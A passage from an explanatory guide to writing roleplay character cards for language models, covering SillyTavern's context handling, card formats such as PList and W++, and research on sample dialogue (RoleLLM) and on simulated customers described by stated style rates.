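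In a window that large, few conversations get long enough for examples to drop out, but the card becomes a smaller share of the prompt. The permanent text and examples make up 43% of what SillyTavern sends when the 4,096-token window fills at 14 messages, but only 5% at 205 messages in the 32,768-token window. The rest is conversation, so the model still receives all of the author's text but also has about a hundred of the character's own replies to imitate. Users who pay by the token may set a lower limit than their model allows, in which case examples drop out sooner, as they do in a smaller window.

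*The Basics*, a guide from the roleplay character site JanitorAI, advised authors in 2025 to stay under 2,500 permanent tokens because a chat's memory may degrade faster above that limit. JanitorAI counts permanent tokens more broadly than SillyTavern does, including the user's persona and the chat memory. It also suggests putting example dialogue in the personality box, where it stays permanently.

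This advice is sound for a small window, though the limit may be too generous. With 2,500 permanent tokens, no separate examples and the same assumptions as before, a 4,096-token window has room for only 8 messages. A 32,768-token window has room for 199, compared with 209 for a card of 1,000 tokens. Ten extra messages are a weak reason to cut a good description by more than half. Context rot, the loss of accuracy in longer texts, is a better reason, but JanitorAI gives no measurements, so the 2,500 figure is best treated as a rule of thumb.

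### Why a late instruction does little

Suppose Agnes has become gracious and long-winded forty messages into a chat. SillyTavern's manual predicts that adding "Answer in one or two short sentences" to the main instruction will have little effect, because of the order of the text in the request.

The main instruction comes before the conversation, so nothing in the text shows that the user added the new sentence after the fortieth message. The text reads as if the instruction had been there from the start and Agnes's twenty long replies were examples of following it. The most plausible continuation is therefore another long reply, because those examples suggest that "one or two short sentences" means three paragraphs. The manual makes the same point about events. The main instruction describes the distant past, and the conversation brings it up to date. If the instruction now says that Agnes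 dislikes the visitor, but the two have spent an hour becoming friends, the text presents the friendship as the more recent development.

This is why the manual calls the history a style guide. The explanation fits how language models work, but the manual presents it as advice and reports no experiment. The strength of the effect must depend on the model. When the system prompt conflicts with the history, newer models may give the prompt more weight than the models hobbyists ran in 2023 did.

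The manual suggests editing the earlier messages so that they no longer set a bad example, or starting a new chat with the new instruction in place. Its simplest remedy is to regenerate the first bad reply before it becomes part of the pattern.

The card has a built-in remedy, post-history instructions, which come after the conversation. "Answer in one or two short sentences" then appears after the twenty long replies and immediately before the model's next one, so it serves as a correction to them. According to the manual, models usually give these final instructions higher priority than the main prompt. SillyTavern normally sends them to chat models as a system message, and to some other models as a user message that does not appear on the screen.

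The end of the request seems best used for one or two instructions about form. A whole personality there would use tokens on every request, and might well make the character display all of its traits in every reply.

SillyTavern can insert lorebook entries and the Author's Note at intermediate positions. The Author's Note is text that the user can insert anywhere in the request, as often as they like. For text inserted into the conversation, *Prompt Manager* measures position as a depth, counted from the end. A depth of 0 is after the last message, and a depth of 1 is just before it. *World Info* states that entries nearer the end have more influence on the output, and a popular method of shortening cards depends on this effect.

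### Manami in 599 tokens

The method comes from kingbri's *MinimALIstic (Ali:Chat Lite)*, a guide first published in June 2023 for people running small models with small context windows. Its example character is Manami, a quantum physics student who doubts her own intelligence. kingbri reports cutting her card from about 1,300 tokens to 599.

Manami's traits go into a PList, a single bracketed list with commas between traits and semicolons between groups. The persona group begins "extroverted, tomboy, athletic, intelligent" and has 26 entries. Other groups cover her clothes, her body, the genre and a few tags, and a two-sentence scenario comes last. Some traits need more than one entry. Manami has many superficial friendships but talks deeply with a few people, so kingbri wrote "makes shallow friendships" and "respects few friends", and added that she and the user are close friends. Without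 that addition, the model might have given the user shallow conversation.

The card conveys Manami's voice through Ali:Chat, a format in which the user interviews the character. She answers three prompts: "Brief life story?", "Appearance?" and "Personality?" Each answer is about a hundred words long and conveys several things at once. When asked about her appearance, for example, she plays with her hair as she explains that she keeps it short for sports and doesn't mind when people take her for a boy. This gives the model a fact, a gesture, an attitude and a way of speaking, in not many more tokens than a plain statement of the same content.

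kingbri puts the interviews in the description field and not in the field for example dialogue. They therefore count as permanent tokens, and SillyTavern never drops them. The PList moves to the Author's Note, inside the conversation and closer to the reply, and the places in Manami's life move to a lorebook. The guide keeps the traits in as few brackets as possible, partly to reduce leakage, in which formatting or content from the definition turns up in the replies.

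The format does reduce the token count, but by less than the two figures suggest. The PList is roughly 200 tokens and the interviews a little over 400, so the 599 may include both, though kingbri does not break it down. Moving the PList to the Author's Note shortens the card further, but SillyTavern still has to send that text. The lorebook does reduce the tokens sent, because the text about Manami's university is included only when somebody mentions it. The format also repeats details on purpose, so Manami's blouse, shorts, flats and light blue hair appear in both the list and an interview.

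Shortening a card was worth the effort in 2023. With 300 tokens reserved for the reply and 150 per message, a card of 1,300 permanent tokens leaves room for two messages in a 2,048-token window, while a card of 599 leaves room for seven, or six if the PList adds to that total. In a 32,768-token window, the same saving adds about five messages to more than two hundred.

kingbri goes further for those who want to save every token. "Light blue hair, short hair, messy hair" becomes "hair(light blue, short, messy)", "smiling widely" becomes "grinning", and actions start with a lower-case letter because capitals can use extra tokens. The guide admits that such trimming may make replies less descriptive, especially on smaller models. That is a poor trade for anyone who is no longer short of space.

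Interviews also suit some characters better than others. Manami likes to chat, so a hundred words about herself are in character. Agnes would answer "Personality?" with "Ask the gulls," which is a good sample of her voice but leaves out the thirty years on the rock. An answer long enough to include them would lead the model to write her as someone who talks about herself at length. For a character of few words, the facts have to go outside the interview.

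### Prose, lists and W++

SillyTavern accepts a description in any format. Its documentation links to guides for several, among them W++, which looks like program code, with each category followed by quoted values in brackets. Agnes's two-sentence description comes out like this in three of them:

| Format | Agnes | Text characters |
|---|---|---|
| Prose | Agnes Tull, 61, has kept the light on Corran Rock for thirty years. She is impatient, dry and proud of her lamp, and she prefers ships to visitors. | 147 |
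| PList | [Agnes Tull: 61, lighthouse keeper on Corran Rock for thirty years, impatient, dry, proud of her lamp, prefers ships to visitors] | 129 |
| W++ | [Character("Agnes Tull") {Age("61") Job("keeps the light on Corran Rock, thirty years") Personality("impatient" + "dry" + "proud of her lamp") Likes("ships") Dislikes("visitors")}] | 180 |

W++ is about a fifth longer than the prose here, and its quotation marks, brackets and plus signs probably make the difference larger in tokens. The PList is about an eighth shorter than the prose. The reduction would be greater for a character like Manami, whose 26 entries would take many sentences to write as prose. But W++ makes a card easy to scan and edit, and an author who fills in categories one by one is less likely to leave out a basic detail such as the character's age.

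The W++ version also changes Agnes slightly. It splits the joking comparison "She prefers ships to visitors" into a like and a dislike, so she now dislikes visitors outright. An author could keep the comparison by typing the whole phrase into one category, but the format encourages single words. In arguing for prose, pixi also advises authors to explain why a character has a trait, such as a past event or a wish to make a certain impression, because the reason helps the model work out how the character would act in a new situation. "Impatient, because every visitor has wanted the same tour for thirty years" gives the model more to work with than "impatient". A list can include such reasons, but adding many of them turns it into prose with brackets.

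pixi goes on to argue that compressed formats mostly existed to save tokens on weak models that no longer matter, and that what a person can read easily a model can too. The guide recommends clean everyday prose of 500 to 1,000 tokens for a simple character and 2,000 to 5,000 for a card with a whole setting. At those lengths headings or tags help to keep one character's description apart from the next, so pixi does not reject structure altogether. The guide also sees little need for lorebooks as a way to save space, on the grounds that irrelevant text in a large window does no harm. That ignores context rot, and pixi elsewhere cautions that a model will randomly forget parts of an overlong card.

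kingbri and pixi both base their advice on months of making characters, and neither cites a controlled comparison of formats. They also may disagree less than they seem to, because they were using different models. kingbri was writing for small open models with context windows of a few thousand tokens, while pixi tells readers to use a leading commercial model such as GPT-4o or Claude and adds that "local models need not apply". A PList might have been the best choice for the small models, and prose for the commercial ones.

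Prose is the sensible default for a new character on a current model. It costs little more than a list at today's prices, it can include reasons and comparisons, and the author can quickly see whether it describes the person they had in mind. Agnes's two-sentence description would need no conversion. Her sample lines need more care than the format of her description does. They are safest in SillyTavern's description field, where the program will not drop them.

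## Sample lines from film scripts: the RoleLLM experiments

kingbri and pixi both argue from experience. To find out what sample lines contribute, someone has to give one model the same character and the same questions with and without the lines, and compare the answers. Wang, Peng and colleagues (2023), in *RoleLLM*, made an early comparison of this kind with GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model. They also tested whether it matters if the lines sit inside a single message or look like earlier turns of the chat.

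### From 940 scripts to a hundred characters

The characters came from 916 English and 24 Chinese scripts, mostly for films and television. Wang and colleagues gave GPT-4 the titles of the English scripts and asked which main characters a reader could recognise from their words alone. They added that a catchphrase or a strange way of speaking would be "even better". They checked the characters that GPT-4 graded most distinctive, had it grade them again, and dropped anyone with fewer than 25 turns of dialogue. That left 95 English characters, including Sherlock Holmes, Jack Sparrow and HAL 9000. The researchers picked five Chinese characters by hand, among them Sun Wukong, the Monkey King of *Journey to the West*.

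GPT-4 then wrote a description of each English character and listed any catchphrases, and the researchers checked both. Holmes's description, about 135 words long, covers his intellect, his friendship with Watson and his enemies, but includes nothing about how he talks except "sharp wit" and "Elementary, my dear Watson". A description like that is a weak alternative to sample lines, because it leaves out the speaking style that the lines show. The researchers wrote the Chinese descriptions themselves, and those may cover speaking style better.

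The sample lines came from the scripts, which software cut into exchanges that end with the character's own line, keeping the stage directions. In one, Holmes knocks out a thug, takes a cigar from the man's pocket and remarks, "Hhhmm, good cigar. Who do you work for?" That line would make little sense as an answer to a visitor's question. Script dialogue is full of such lines, which depend on what is happening on screen.

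For each new question, the software used BM25, a standard search formula, to retrieve the five best-matching exchanges. BM25 scores a passage by the words it shares with the question, giving rare words more weight and lowering the scores of long passages. If Agnes Tull had a script of her own, the question "Were you ever frightened out here?" would bring up exchanges containing "frightened", but the search could easily miss the one in which she describes the night the lamp failed without using that word. SillyTavern's lorebook keywords can miss relevant entries for the same reason.

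### Three prompts for the same question

Every version of the prompt began with the same system message, which gave the character's name, description and catchphrases. It instructed the model to imitate the character's speech fully, hide that it was an AI, and not be "verbose or too formal or polite". The versions differed in what came between this message and the question. GPT-4 also ranked the three answers to each question from best to worst.

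| Version | Between the system message and the question | Ranked first | Average rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Description alone | Nothing | 9.3% | 2.4 |
| Examples inside the prompt | Five exchanges in the user's message, followed by a request to change the subject but keep the style | 29.8% | 1.9 |
| Examples as turns | The same kind of exchanges, each divided into a user message and an assistant message | 63.3% | 1.5 |

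With three methods being ranked, each would come first about 33% of the time by chance. (The percentages add up to slightly more than 100, presumably because the judge sometimes tied two answers for first.) The description alone did badly, but its average rank of 2.4 means that it still matched or beat a given rival roughly three times in ten.

These figures cover only the five Chinese characters, and each answer was a single reply to a single question. The name "description alone" is slightly misleading, since that version included catchphrases, which gave some sample of the character's speech. It was also five exchanges shorter than the other two versions, so the comparison mixes the effect of sample dialogue with the effect of having more text about the character.

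The two versions with examples make a better controlled comparison because they are about the same length, but they differ in one way besides layout. Only the version with the examples inside the prompt included a request to "switch topics" before answering. The software had chosen those examples for their relevance to the question, so this was an instruction to move on from material that might have helped the model. This request could explain some of the gap between 29.8% and 63.3%.

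The lines seem to have helped with voice much more than with facts. In a separate test, Wang and colleagues compared the models' answers with reference answers about each character, using a score that rises with the length of the word sequence they share. GPT-4 scored almost the same with the system message alone (23.4) as with retrieved lines (23.6). Playing Jack Sparrow, GPT-4 sounded like a pirate, but when asked about his most prized possession, it chose his compass partly because "it once belonged to the infamous Captain Jack Sparrow", as if Sparrow were someone else.

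Retrieved lines lowered the scores of two smaller models that Wang and colleagues had trained for roleplay. The model trained mainly on English fell from 38.1 to 36.7, and the one trained on Chinese fell from 34.1 to 25.3. The researchers suspect that irrelevant lines distracted the models. An author who writes sample lines by hand can avoid most of this problem by keeping them relevant to the character.

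### Why earlier turns may work better

Wang and colleagues suggest that training chat models to follow a conversation weakened their ability to learn from examples in a prompt. A chat model would then treat sample dialogue in the user's message as material someone has shown it, but treat the same lines as its own earlier replies if they appear as assistant messages.

This fits SillyTavern's advice that the message history acts as a style guide. *Beyond Borrowed Histories* (Zhu, Du and colleagues, 2026) provides newer evidence that a character's earlier replies influence its later ones. The researchers took five real roleplay conversations of more than 20 turns and rewrote only the character's side, once to improve it and once to degrade it, while keeping the events of the story the same. Four models then continued each version. On a five-point scale, their replies scored about 0.21 points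 higher after the improved history than after the original, and 0.13 lower after the degraded one.

Those effects are modest, and Zhu and colleagues varied the quality of the earlier replies, not their layout. Their experiment supports the idea that text in the assistant's turns steers a model, but it can't confirm that the same text would steer it less if placed elsewhere. Layout may also have mattered more in 2023, as current models may be better at using a sample wherever it appears.

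An author who can edit the request can easily try this method by turning Agnes's two sample lines into replies to two earlier visitors and placing them before her greeting. However, the model may treat these exchanges as events in the story. Agnes might tell the new visitor that he is the second person to ask about the lamp today, which would be confusing if it happened often. A sentence in the system message marking the exchanges as samples should reduce this risk, though it might also weaken the method's effect.

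### What a judge can mistake for Sheldon Cooper

The judge's instructions explain part of the result. GPT-4 had to rank the answers by how much they revealed about the character and how strong the voice was, with the rule "The more distinctive the speaking style, the better". The rule has no penalty for overdoing the style. By that standard, an Agnes who tells the visitor to wipe his feet in every reply would rank above one who says it only once, at the door.

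Wang and colleagues also had people review samples of the dialogue generated for their dataset, and the reviewers' examples show that an answer can be distinctive without being good. Asked for three objects made of plastic, Sheldon Cooper, the physicist from *The Big Bang Theory*, lists a toothbrush, a water bottle and a credit card, names several polymers, and ends with "Bazinga!" On the show he says this after a joke, but his answer here doesn't contain one. Gregory House, the television doctor, corrects a sentence about croissants, wonders whether the croissants were lying, and calls the user "my dear Watson", which is Sherlock Holmes's phrase.

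The reviewers decided that both answers reflected the character's style but did not embody it "correctly and elegantly". Of all the answers they reviewed, 84% passed on style and 77% passed the stricter test, so about one in twelve answers with the right style had something else wrong with it. A judge who prefers the more distinctive answer may well reward such mistakes.

RoleLLM also used GPT-4 to pick characters with catchphrases and included those catchphrases in every prompt, which adds to the problem with the judge. Such characters are the easiest to imitate from samples and to overdo. A quiet character without catchphrases might gain less from sample lines, or gain in ways that this judge's scores would not reflect.

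It is hard to say how much this inflated the result for examples laid out as turns. GPT-4 wrote all three answers, so a bias toward its own writing should not favour any of them, and both versions with examples contained script lines to copy. But if the model copies more from lines presented as its own earlier replies, the judge's preference for copied lines would exaggerate the advantage of using turns. Wang and colleagues had three graduate students judge other comparisons, and their judgements sometimes differed widely from GPT-4's. The students preferred the Chinese roleplay model to the prompted GPT-4 in 52.4% of cases, while the GPT-4 judge preferred it in 36.4%.

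### When the model has never heard of the character

Before using GPT-4 to describe a character, Wang and colleagues checked that it had good knowledge of the character. So even the version with no sample dialogue had the help of a familiar name, which Agnes's author lacks.

Rupprecht, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *RAGs to Riches*, use a formula that helps to show why this matters. In a simplified form, it is

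P(next token | prompt) = Σ P(next token | z, prompt) × P(z | prompt)

Here z is a concept the model learned in training, which for this purpose can mean a type of speaker, and the sum runs over all such concepts. The name "Sherlock Holmes" puts nearly all the probability on one speaker before the model processes any sample lines, while "Agnes Tull, lighthouse keeper" spreads it over every type of keeper the model learned, gruff or kindly. Each sample line lowers the probability of speakers who would be unlikely to say it, and "Wipe your feet" rules out most of the kindly keepers.

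On this account, lines that the model already knows from training should have little effect, which is one of Rupprecht and colleagues' hypotheses. That is hard to reconcile with RoleLLM, where lines from well-known scripts seem to have made a large difference. Perhaps the name identifies the speaker but not how strongly to play the part, and the sample lines move the model away from its polite assistant persona. GPT-4 may also have known the five Chinese characters less well than it knew Holmes. If the formula is roughly right, sample lines should help an original character even more than they helped these characters, but nobody seems to have measured this.

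*Rethinking Role-Playing Evaluation* describes an experiment in which Peng and Chen replaced each character's name with a placeholder throughout the prompt. On a five-point scale, GPT-4o's average score for consistency with the character fell from 2.884 to 2.792. Gemini 2.0 Flash went from 3.251 to 3.229 and Llama 3.1 405B from 2.907 to 2.913, and neither change was statistically significant. These effects are much smaller than one would expect from removing a famous name, but the researchers hid only the name of the character the model was playing. A model can easily recognize Harry Potter from a prompt about an unnamed boy whose friends are Ron and Hermione.

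A little more description helped make up for the missing name. When Peng and Chen added a four-letter personality type and an explanation of the letters, GPT-4o's score on a subset of the characters rose from 2.801 to as much as 2.975. Gemini improved slightly, and Llama did not improve. Types that the models worked out by taking a personality test in character did about as well as types that fans had voted for.

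Facts about a character are harder to replace than the character's speaking style. *RoleRAG* (2025) reports that models do worse on questions about less common characters. *Dynamic Context Adaptation for Consistent Role-Playing Agents with Retrieval-Augmented Generations* (2025) tested three models on 15 characters without reference material, and the models' accuracy ranged from 19% to 50%. Wang and colleagues found the same difference between facts and style when they tested their English roleplay model on ten characters left out of its training. Given only a description and catchphrases, it scored 41.3 for speaking style, compared with 13.2 for the model they had started from, but the two scored 25.7 and 25.5 on knowledge of the character.

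Agnes has no facts outside her prompt, so her author has to write down anything that must stay the same, such as the dog's name. The model will make up whatever the author leaves out, and nobody can call its first answer wrong because the prompt has nothing to check it against.

In *PersonaArena*, Shi, Lian and colleagues (2026) object to famous characters for another reason. These characters are often exaggerated or idealised, so a model that plays them well may not play an ordinary person believably. Shi and colleagues instead built 1,000 personas from people's blog posts. Agnes falls between the two, since she is invented and slightly exaggerated but has no catchphrase the public would recognise.

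An earlier study suggests that a description alone can work quite well for invented characters. In *Crafting Customisable Characters with LLMs*, Yang, Liu and colleagues (2024) created 68 characters from lists of careers, ambitions, traits and skills. One is Zephyr Orion, an astronaut who paints, whose profile describes his voice as "a playful and jovial tone". GPT-4 played these characters from a descriptive paragraph, and human raters gave it an average of 5.55 out of 7. But GPT-4 had also written the profiles, so they may describe characters that are easy for it to play. Yang and colleagues did not test the same prompts with sample lines added.

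### What newer experiments change at once

RoleLLM is now three years old, and more recent work has not settled its main question. *COSER* (2025), a project on playing established characters, reports that models consistently benefit when software retrieves a character's past experiences and conversations for them. This is encouraging for sample dialogue but does not isolate its effect, because the models also received facts from the experiences, and the conversations supplied facts as well as voice.

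Rupprecht and colleagues transcribed celebrities' speech from recordings made after the model's training ended, so that the lines would be new to it. They labelled each sample as angry, happy or neutral and sorted the catchphrases by use: opening a reply, ending one or only quoting a number. Across 453 interactions, model judges found the resulting replies more authentic than those from a prompt without examples or with ordinary sample dialogue.

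The labels are a sensible answer to Sheldon's "Bazinga!" problem. Agnes's author could note that "Wipe your feet" is only for someone who has just come in. But the method changes the source of the lines, their labels and the surrounding instructions at once, so we can't tell which change helped. Rupprecht and colleagues also report that when users tried to throw the model off, its replies reused on average 35% more tokens from the samples than replies from other methods did. They treat this as evidence that the model was using its examples, but it could equally be a sign of unwanted copying, since a reply made up of old phrases would also score high.

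No published experiment up to December 2026 appears to add or remove sample dialogue for a current model while holding the rest of the prompt constant. The most important thing to control is length. If one prompt has 300 tokens of description and another has the same description plus 300 tokens of dialogue, the second could win because it contains more information. The extra 300 tokens have to be there in every version:

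| Version | First 300 tokens | Other 300 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Description only | Who Agnes is | A description of how she talks |
| Dialogue in the prompt | The same | Her sample exchanges, in the system message |
| Dialogue as turns | The same | The same exchanges, as earlier messages |
| Plain dialogue | The same | The same exchanges as earlier messages, with her answers reworded in a neutral voice |

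The description of how she talks should contain as much about her voice as the exchanges do, or the test will repeat the weakness of Holmes's 135 words. *From Memory to Behavior* (2026) provides a prompt for writing one, which a model uses to turn a character's dialogue into short claims about word choice and verbal habits, each with a confidence score. For Agnes, the claims might be that she answers in fragments and often ends with an order. The last version in the table tests whether her voice makes the difference or any exchange containing the same facts would work as well.

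The characters should be original, so that the model has not seen them in training, and some should have no catchphrases. The sample lines should stay the same for every question, since retrieval would bring in different facts each time. Human judges should compare the replies without knowing which prompt produced each one. They should choose the reply that sounds more like the character and separately judge whether either is overdone. About 200 independent comparisons would give an 80% chance of detecting a true preference of 60 to 40, and more would be needed if many of the questions went to the same character.

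The researchers would also have to test longer conversations. Wang and colleagues designed their framework for single questions, where five sample exchanges are the only dialogue the model sees. By Agnes's fortieth reply, her own earlier answers outnumber her two sample lines by nearly twenty to one, and an advantage that was obvious at the start may have disappeared.

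## Adjectives and sample phrases against stated rates of style

An author can also state how often a character does something, as in "Agnes rarely asks a question and never says sorry". In October 2026, Konnelly and colleagues at Dialpad, a business phone company, compared characters described this way with characters described with adjectives and sample phrases.

Their characters were simulated customers, which companies use to test automated service agents. One model plays a person with a problem, and the agent has to solve it. When Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Simulation*, changed only the model playing the customer, the agent's success rate went from 67.0% to 75.9%.

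Simulated customers also tend to be too polite. Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, gave 451 people the same customer roles as 31 models. They found polite words in 15.3% of the people's messages and 49.0% of GPT-4o's. Of the people's messages, 29.0% were three words or fewer, compared with 1.0% of GPT-4o's.

### The Anxious Inquirer, written twice

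Konnelly and colleagues wrote eight customers, including a Frustrated Complainer, a Busy Multitasker and an Anxious Inquirer, in two versions each. In paraphrase, the Anxious Inquirer looks like this:

| | Adjective version | Rate version |
|---|---|---|
| Who it is | A nervous user who wants confirmation before every step | A cautious person who fears mistakes, is uneasy with technology and double-checks everything |
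| Temperament | Hesitant, repetitive, apologetic, in need of reassurance | Anxiety 6, certainty 2, persistence 8. A refusal on policy grounds (5) is more upsetting than being rushed (3) |
| Aims and tactics | To avoid a costly mistake, understand each step and feel confident | Gives full details only once reassured |
| Style | Medium length, high formality, no jargon, many questions | Medium length, apologetic tone, no jargon, many questions, many hedges, many polite phrases |
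| Example phrases | Four, among them an apology for asking so much | None |
| Rules | None | A list of things the customer must and must not do |

The rate version is based on an idea from sociolinguistics, the study of language in social life, that a persona consists of a speaker's repeated choices of wording. The adjective version treats the persona as an underlying character from which the model has to infer the wording.

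Each rate is stated only as none, low, medium or high. The rates cover eight features: questions, message length, hedges such as "maybe", polite phrases, fillers such as "um", words in capitals, internet acronyms such as "lol", and how positive or negative the wording is. A sociolinguist set each level by hand. The model receives the levels for only one customer, so it has to infer what "high" means without any information on how the other seven talk.

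The rules turn these levels into commands and tell the model not to behave like an assistant. The printed example leaves them out.

The adjective version also sets a level for questions and for length, so the two versions overlap more than their labels suggest. Konnelly and colleagues report no prompt lengths, but by a rough count the printed adjective text has about 750 characters and the printed rate text about 950, excluding any rules. Some of the rate version's advantage could come from its extra length.

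### Two ways to score a customer

Distinguishability measures whether the eight customers sound like eight different people. Software joins everything a customer typed in one conversation and counts the sequences of two to four characters, which reflect spelling, word endings and small words more than subject matter. It then computes how similar each pair of conversations is. The score, called AUC, is the probability that a random pair of conversations with the same customer is more alike than a random pair with different customers. A score of 1 means perfect separation, and 0.5 is chance.

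In this experiment, though, a model that ignored the persona would probably score below 0.5. Every customer went through the same five scenarios once with each agent, so two conversations with the same customer always concern different problems, while a fifth of the pairs with different customers concern the same problem and share much of its vocabulary. If two conversations about the same problem were always more alike than two about different problems, the score would be 0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0 = 0.4. Konnelly and colleagues argue that the topic cancels out, and they got about 0.5 when they shuffled the customers' labels. But shuffling removes the imbalance, because it lets two conversations about the same problem carry the same customer's name.

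Adherence is about whether the customers differ in the way their author intended. For each feature, the researchers ranked the customers by assigned level and by how often they actually used the feature, then compared the rankings with a statistic called Kendall's tau. Leaving aside an adjustment for ties, it is

τ = (pairs in the right order − pairs in the wrong order) / all pairs

Suppose three customers have low, medium and high levels of hedging, and the last two come out in the wrong order. Two pairs are in the right order and one is not, so τ is (2 − 1) / 3, or 0.33. A perfect ranking gives 1, no relationship gives 0 and a complete reversal gives −1.

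Tau measures only how the personas rank on each feature, so an Anxious Inquirer who hedges in every sentence scores as well as one who hedges in every third sentence, as long as the other personas hedge less. Tau also covers exactly the features listed in the rate version, most of which are missing from the adjective version, so the rate version should score higher. Distinguishability is the fairer test because it doesn't depend on that list.

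### Six of ten

The customers talked to five service agents, in real estate, healthcare, agriculture, car sales and repair, and technical support. Ten model set-ups played the customers, nine in text and one in speech. Two used the same Gemini model with different amounts of reasoning. After discarding technical failures, Konnelly and colleagues had 4,103 usable conversations. Each cell gives the score for the adjective version, then for the rate version.

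| Model playing the customer | Distinguishability | Adherence |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.565, 0.670 | 0.236, 0.634 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.517, 0.612 | 0.368, 0.521 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.509, 0.651 | 0.315, 0.604 |
| GPT-5 mini | 0.449, 0.636 | 0.153, 0.573 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.483, 0.593 | 0.194, 0.428 |
| GPT-4o Realtime (speech) | 0.477, 0.608 | 0.255, 0.489 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash, low reasoning | 0.408, 0.423 | −0.042, −0.032 |
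| Gemini 3.5 Flash, high reasoning | 0.481, 0.482 | −0.041, 0.014 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.417, 0.414 | 0.023, 0.023 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 0.403, 0.426 | −0.089, −0.065 |

Six of the ten clearly improved on both measures. Even the best distinguishability score, 0.670 for Claude Opus 5, means the same-customer pair was the more similar one only about two times in three. The gain remained when the researchers cut every transcript to 150 characters, so longer messages do not explain it.

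Most of the improvement in adherence came from habits that assistants lack. For GPT-5 mini, tau rose from 0 to 0.838 for internet acronyms, from 0.033 to 0.653 for fillers and from 0.071 to 0.680 for hedges. Politeness had less room to improve and rose from 0.602 to 0.737. Tau for questions was low in both versions (0.078 and 0.191), perhaps because how much a customer asks depends on what the agent has just said.

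*Generating Diverse Personas for User Simulators to Test Interview Dialogue Systems* (2026) also found that stated levels had more effect than traits. Adding personality traits to simulated interviewees barely changed how much their answers varied in length (a standard deviation of 8.2, against 8.0 without the traits). Telling them how elaborately to answer raised the standard deviation to 17.7.

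Stated rates helped least with customers whose style consists of leaving things out. The Busy Multitasker and the Tech-Savvy Expert stayed hard to tell apart from other customers on every model. With Claude Opus 5, the Busy Multitasker's conversations were less similar to each other (0.193 on average) than to other customers' conversations (0.238). Agnes Tull, who is brief and never apologises, is a character of this kind. But the measure may explain some of this failure, because very short messages have few character sequences in common even when the same person writes them.

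The Gemini and Gemma results are strange. Konnelly and colleagues attribute them to the model family and how Google trained it. Yet three of the four set-ups scored between 0.40 and 0.43 on distinguishability, about the expected score for a model that never received the persona, and none of the four seems to have produced an "um" or "lol" in either version. The models may have received the persona but not followed it, or there may have been a fault in how the software passed them the prompt, which the researchers do not discuss.

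Results from a slightly older Gemini model make it less likely that Gemini resists style instructions. *Investigating Assistant Bias in LLM User Simulators Using a Role Vector* (Jeong, Lee and colleagues, 2026) compared models playing students in maths tutoring with the real students. Gemini 3 Flash scored 3.05 out of 5 with a basic prompt. It scored 3.73, the best result of any model tested, with a profile of the student, the student's usual message length and an instruction to reason first. The Dialpad results are therefore not yet a good reason to avoid Gemini for character work.

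### What the rules contribute

Konnelly and colleagues then removed the rules from the rate version and ran GPT-5 mini again. The other scores differ slightly from those above because they include only conversations that worked both with and without the rules.

| Version | Distinguishability | Adherence |
|---|---|---|
| Adjectives and example phrases | 0.453 | 0.181 |
| Rates alone | 0.518 | 0.489 |
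| Rates and rules | 0.652 | 0.619 |

Rates alone account for 70% of the total gain in adherence, but only a third of the gain in distinguishability. A model told that its customer hedges a lot does hedge more, but otherwise sounds much as it does when playing the other seven customers. The researchers think that without the rules, the model falls back on its helpful assistant persona and gives every customer a similar voice. The benefit of rates alone was small but consistent. The reported p-value, 0.031, is the lowest this kind of test can produce with five agents, so all five must have improved.

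They did not test adjectives combined with rules. If the rules would have helped the adjective version just as much, most of the distinctness comes from telling the model how not to behave, and the format of the rest of the definition matters less. An author can add such rules to any character definition. The rules mixed requests with prohibitions, so the result does not test SillyTavern's advice to prefer requests.

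Jeong and colleagues found the pull of the assistant persona inside a model. They had Qwen 3.5 9B, a small open model, reflect on 720 real conversations, once from the user's point of view and once from the assistant's. For each conversation they recorded the model's activations, the internal numbers it computes as it processes text. The average difference,

v = mean(activations as user − activations as assistant)

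gives a direction that leads away from the assistant and towards the user. Assistant traits such as cooperativeness mostly pointed the opposite way. When the researchers added v to the activations while the model wrote, its messages became shorter and more casual.

Too strong a push made the model exaggerate students' doubt. Real students expressed doubt in 33.7% of their messages, the unaltered model in 39.4%, and the model under the strongest push in 57.2%. The strongest push also tended to obscure each student's own writing habits. When a judge ranked four strengths, from no push to the strongest, by how clearly those habits came through, the strongest came last 38.4% of the time, compared with 25% by chance. Evidently, a model pushed away from the assistant persona can end up as a generic user. The Dialpad rules probably avoided this because they were partly based on each customer's own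 levels.

### A stronger model is not always a better actor

Among the Claude models, the smallest, Haiku 4.5, gained the most distinguishability from the rate version (0.141), followed by Opus 5 (0.105) and Sonnet 5 (0.095). But Opus 5 had the highest distinguishability in both versions and the highest adherence in the rate version. These results show that a capable model is not necessarily easy to steer, but they don't show that capability makes steering harder.

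Zhou and colleagues' comparison of models with real customers supports the cautious reading. Outside OpenAI's GPT series, a model's standing on Chatbot Arena, where people vote for the better of two answers, did not reliably predict how closely the model resembled those customers.

Naous, Laban and colleagues (2025), in *Flipping the Dialogue*, went further and concluded that "better assistants yield worse simulators". They trained a model on the users' side of real conversations. It matched real users' language much better than prompted assistants did, but it has not replaced them. Konnelly and colleagues left it out because they found it too unstable. On Zhou and colleagues' 100-point scale of likeness to real customers, it scored 62.0, while the best general model, DeepSeek-V3.1, scored 76.0.

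Size does matter for very small models. Shi and colleagues report that Qwen3-1.7B often fell into repetition and stock phrases, while GPT-5.1 and Qwen3-32B more often kept the deeper structure of a persona. A model probably needs some minimum ability to play a persona at all, and beyond that its training may matter more than its general ability.

Larger models can also change a feature by the right amount but alter others they weren't asked to change. Chang, Schnabel and colleagues (2025), in *A Course Correction in Steerability Evaluation*, asked models to rewrite texts with "slightly" or "much" more or less of certain measurable features. Llama 3.1 70B came closer to the requested amounts than the 8B version did, but side effects remained common in larger and newer models. When asked to make a text harder to read, Llama 3.3 70B tended to make it more formal too. Its error was 0.535 for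 combinations that went against such tendencies, such as harder to read but less formal, and 0.404 for combinations that went with them. A long-winded and rude character is therefore likely to be harder to produce than a long-winded and polite one.

### Faithful but unnatural

The Dialpad customers who met their politeness target by repeating one phrase of thanks would get a perfect adherence score. A prompt meant to make customers sound natural can have the opposite problem and overshoot. Zhou and colleagues wrote such a prompt for GPT-5 mini, the model that gained most from the rate version in the Dialpad study. The prompt told the simulated customer to reveal information gradually, vary its tone, express uncertainty, push back and show frustration after errors.

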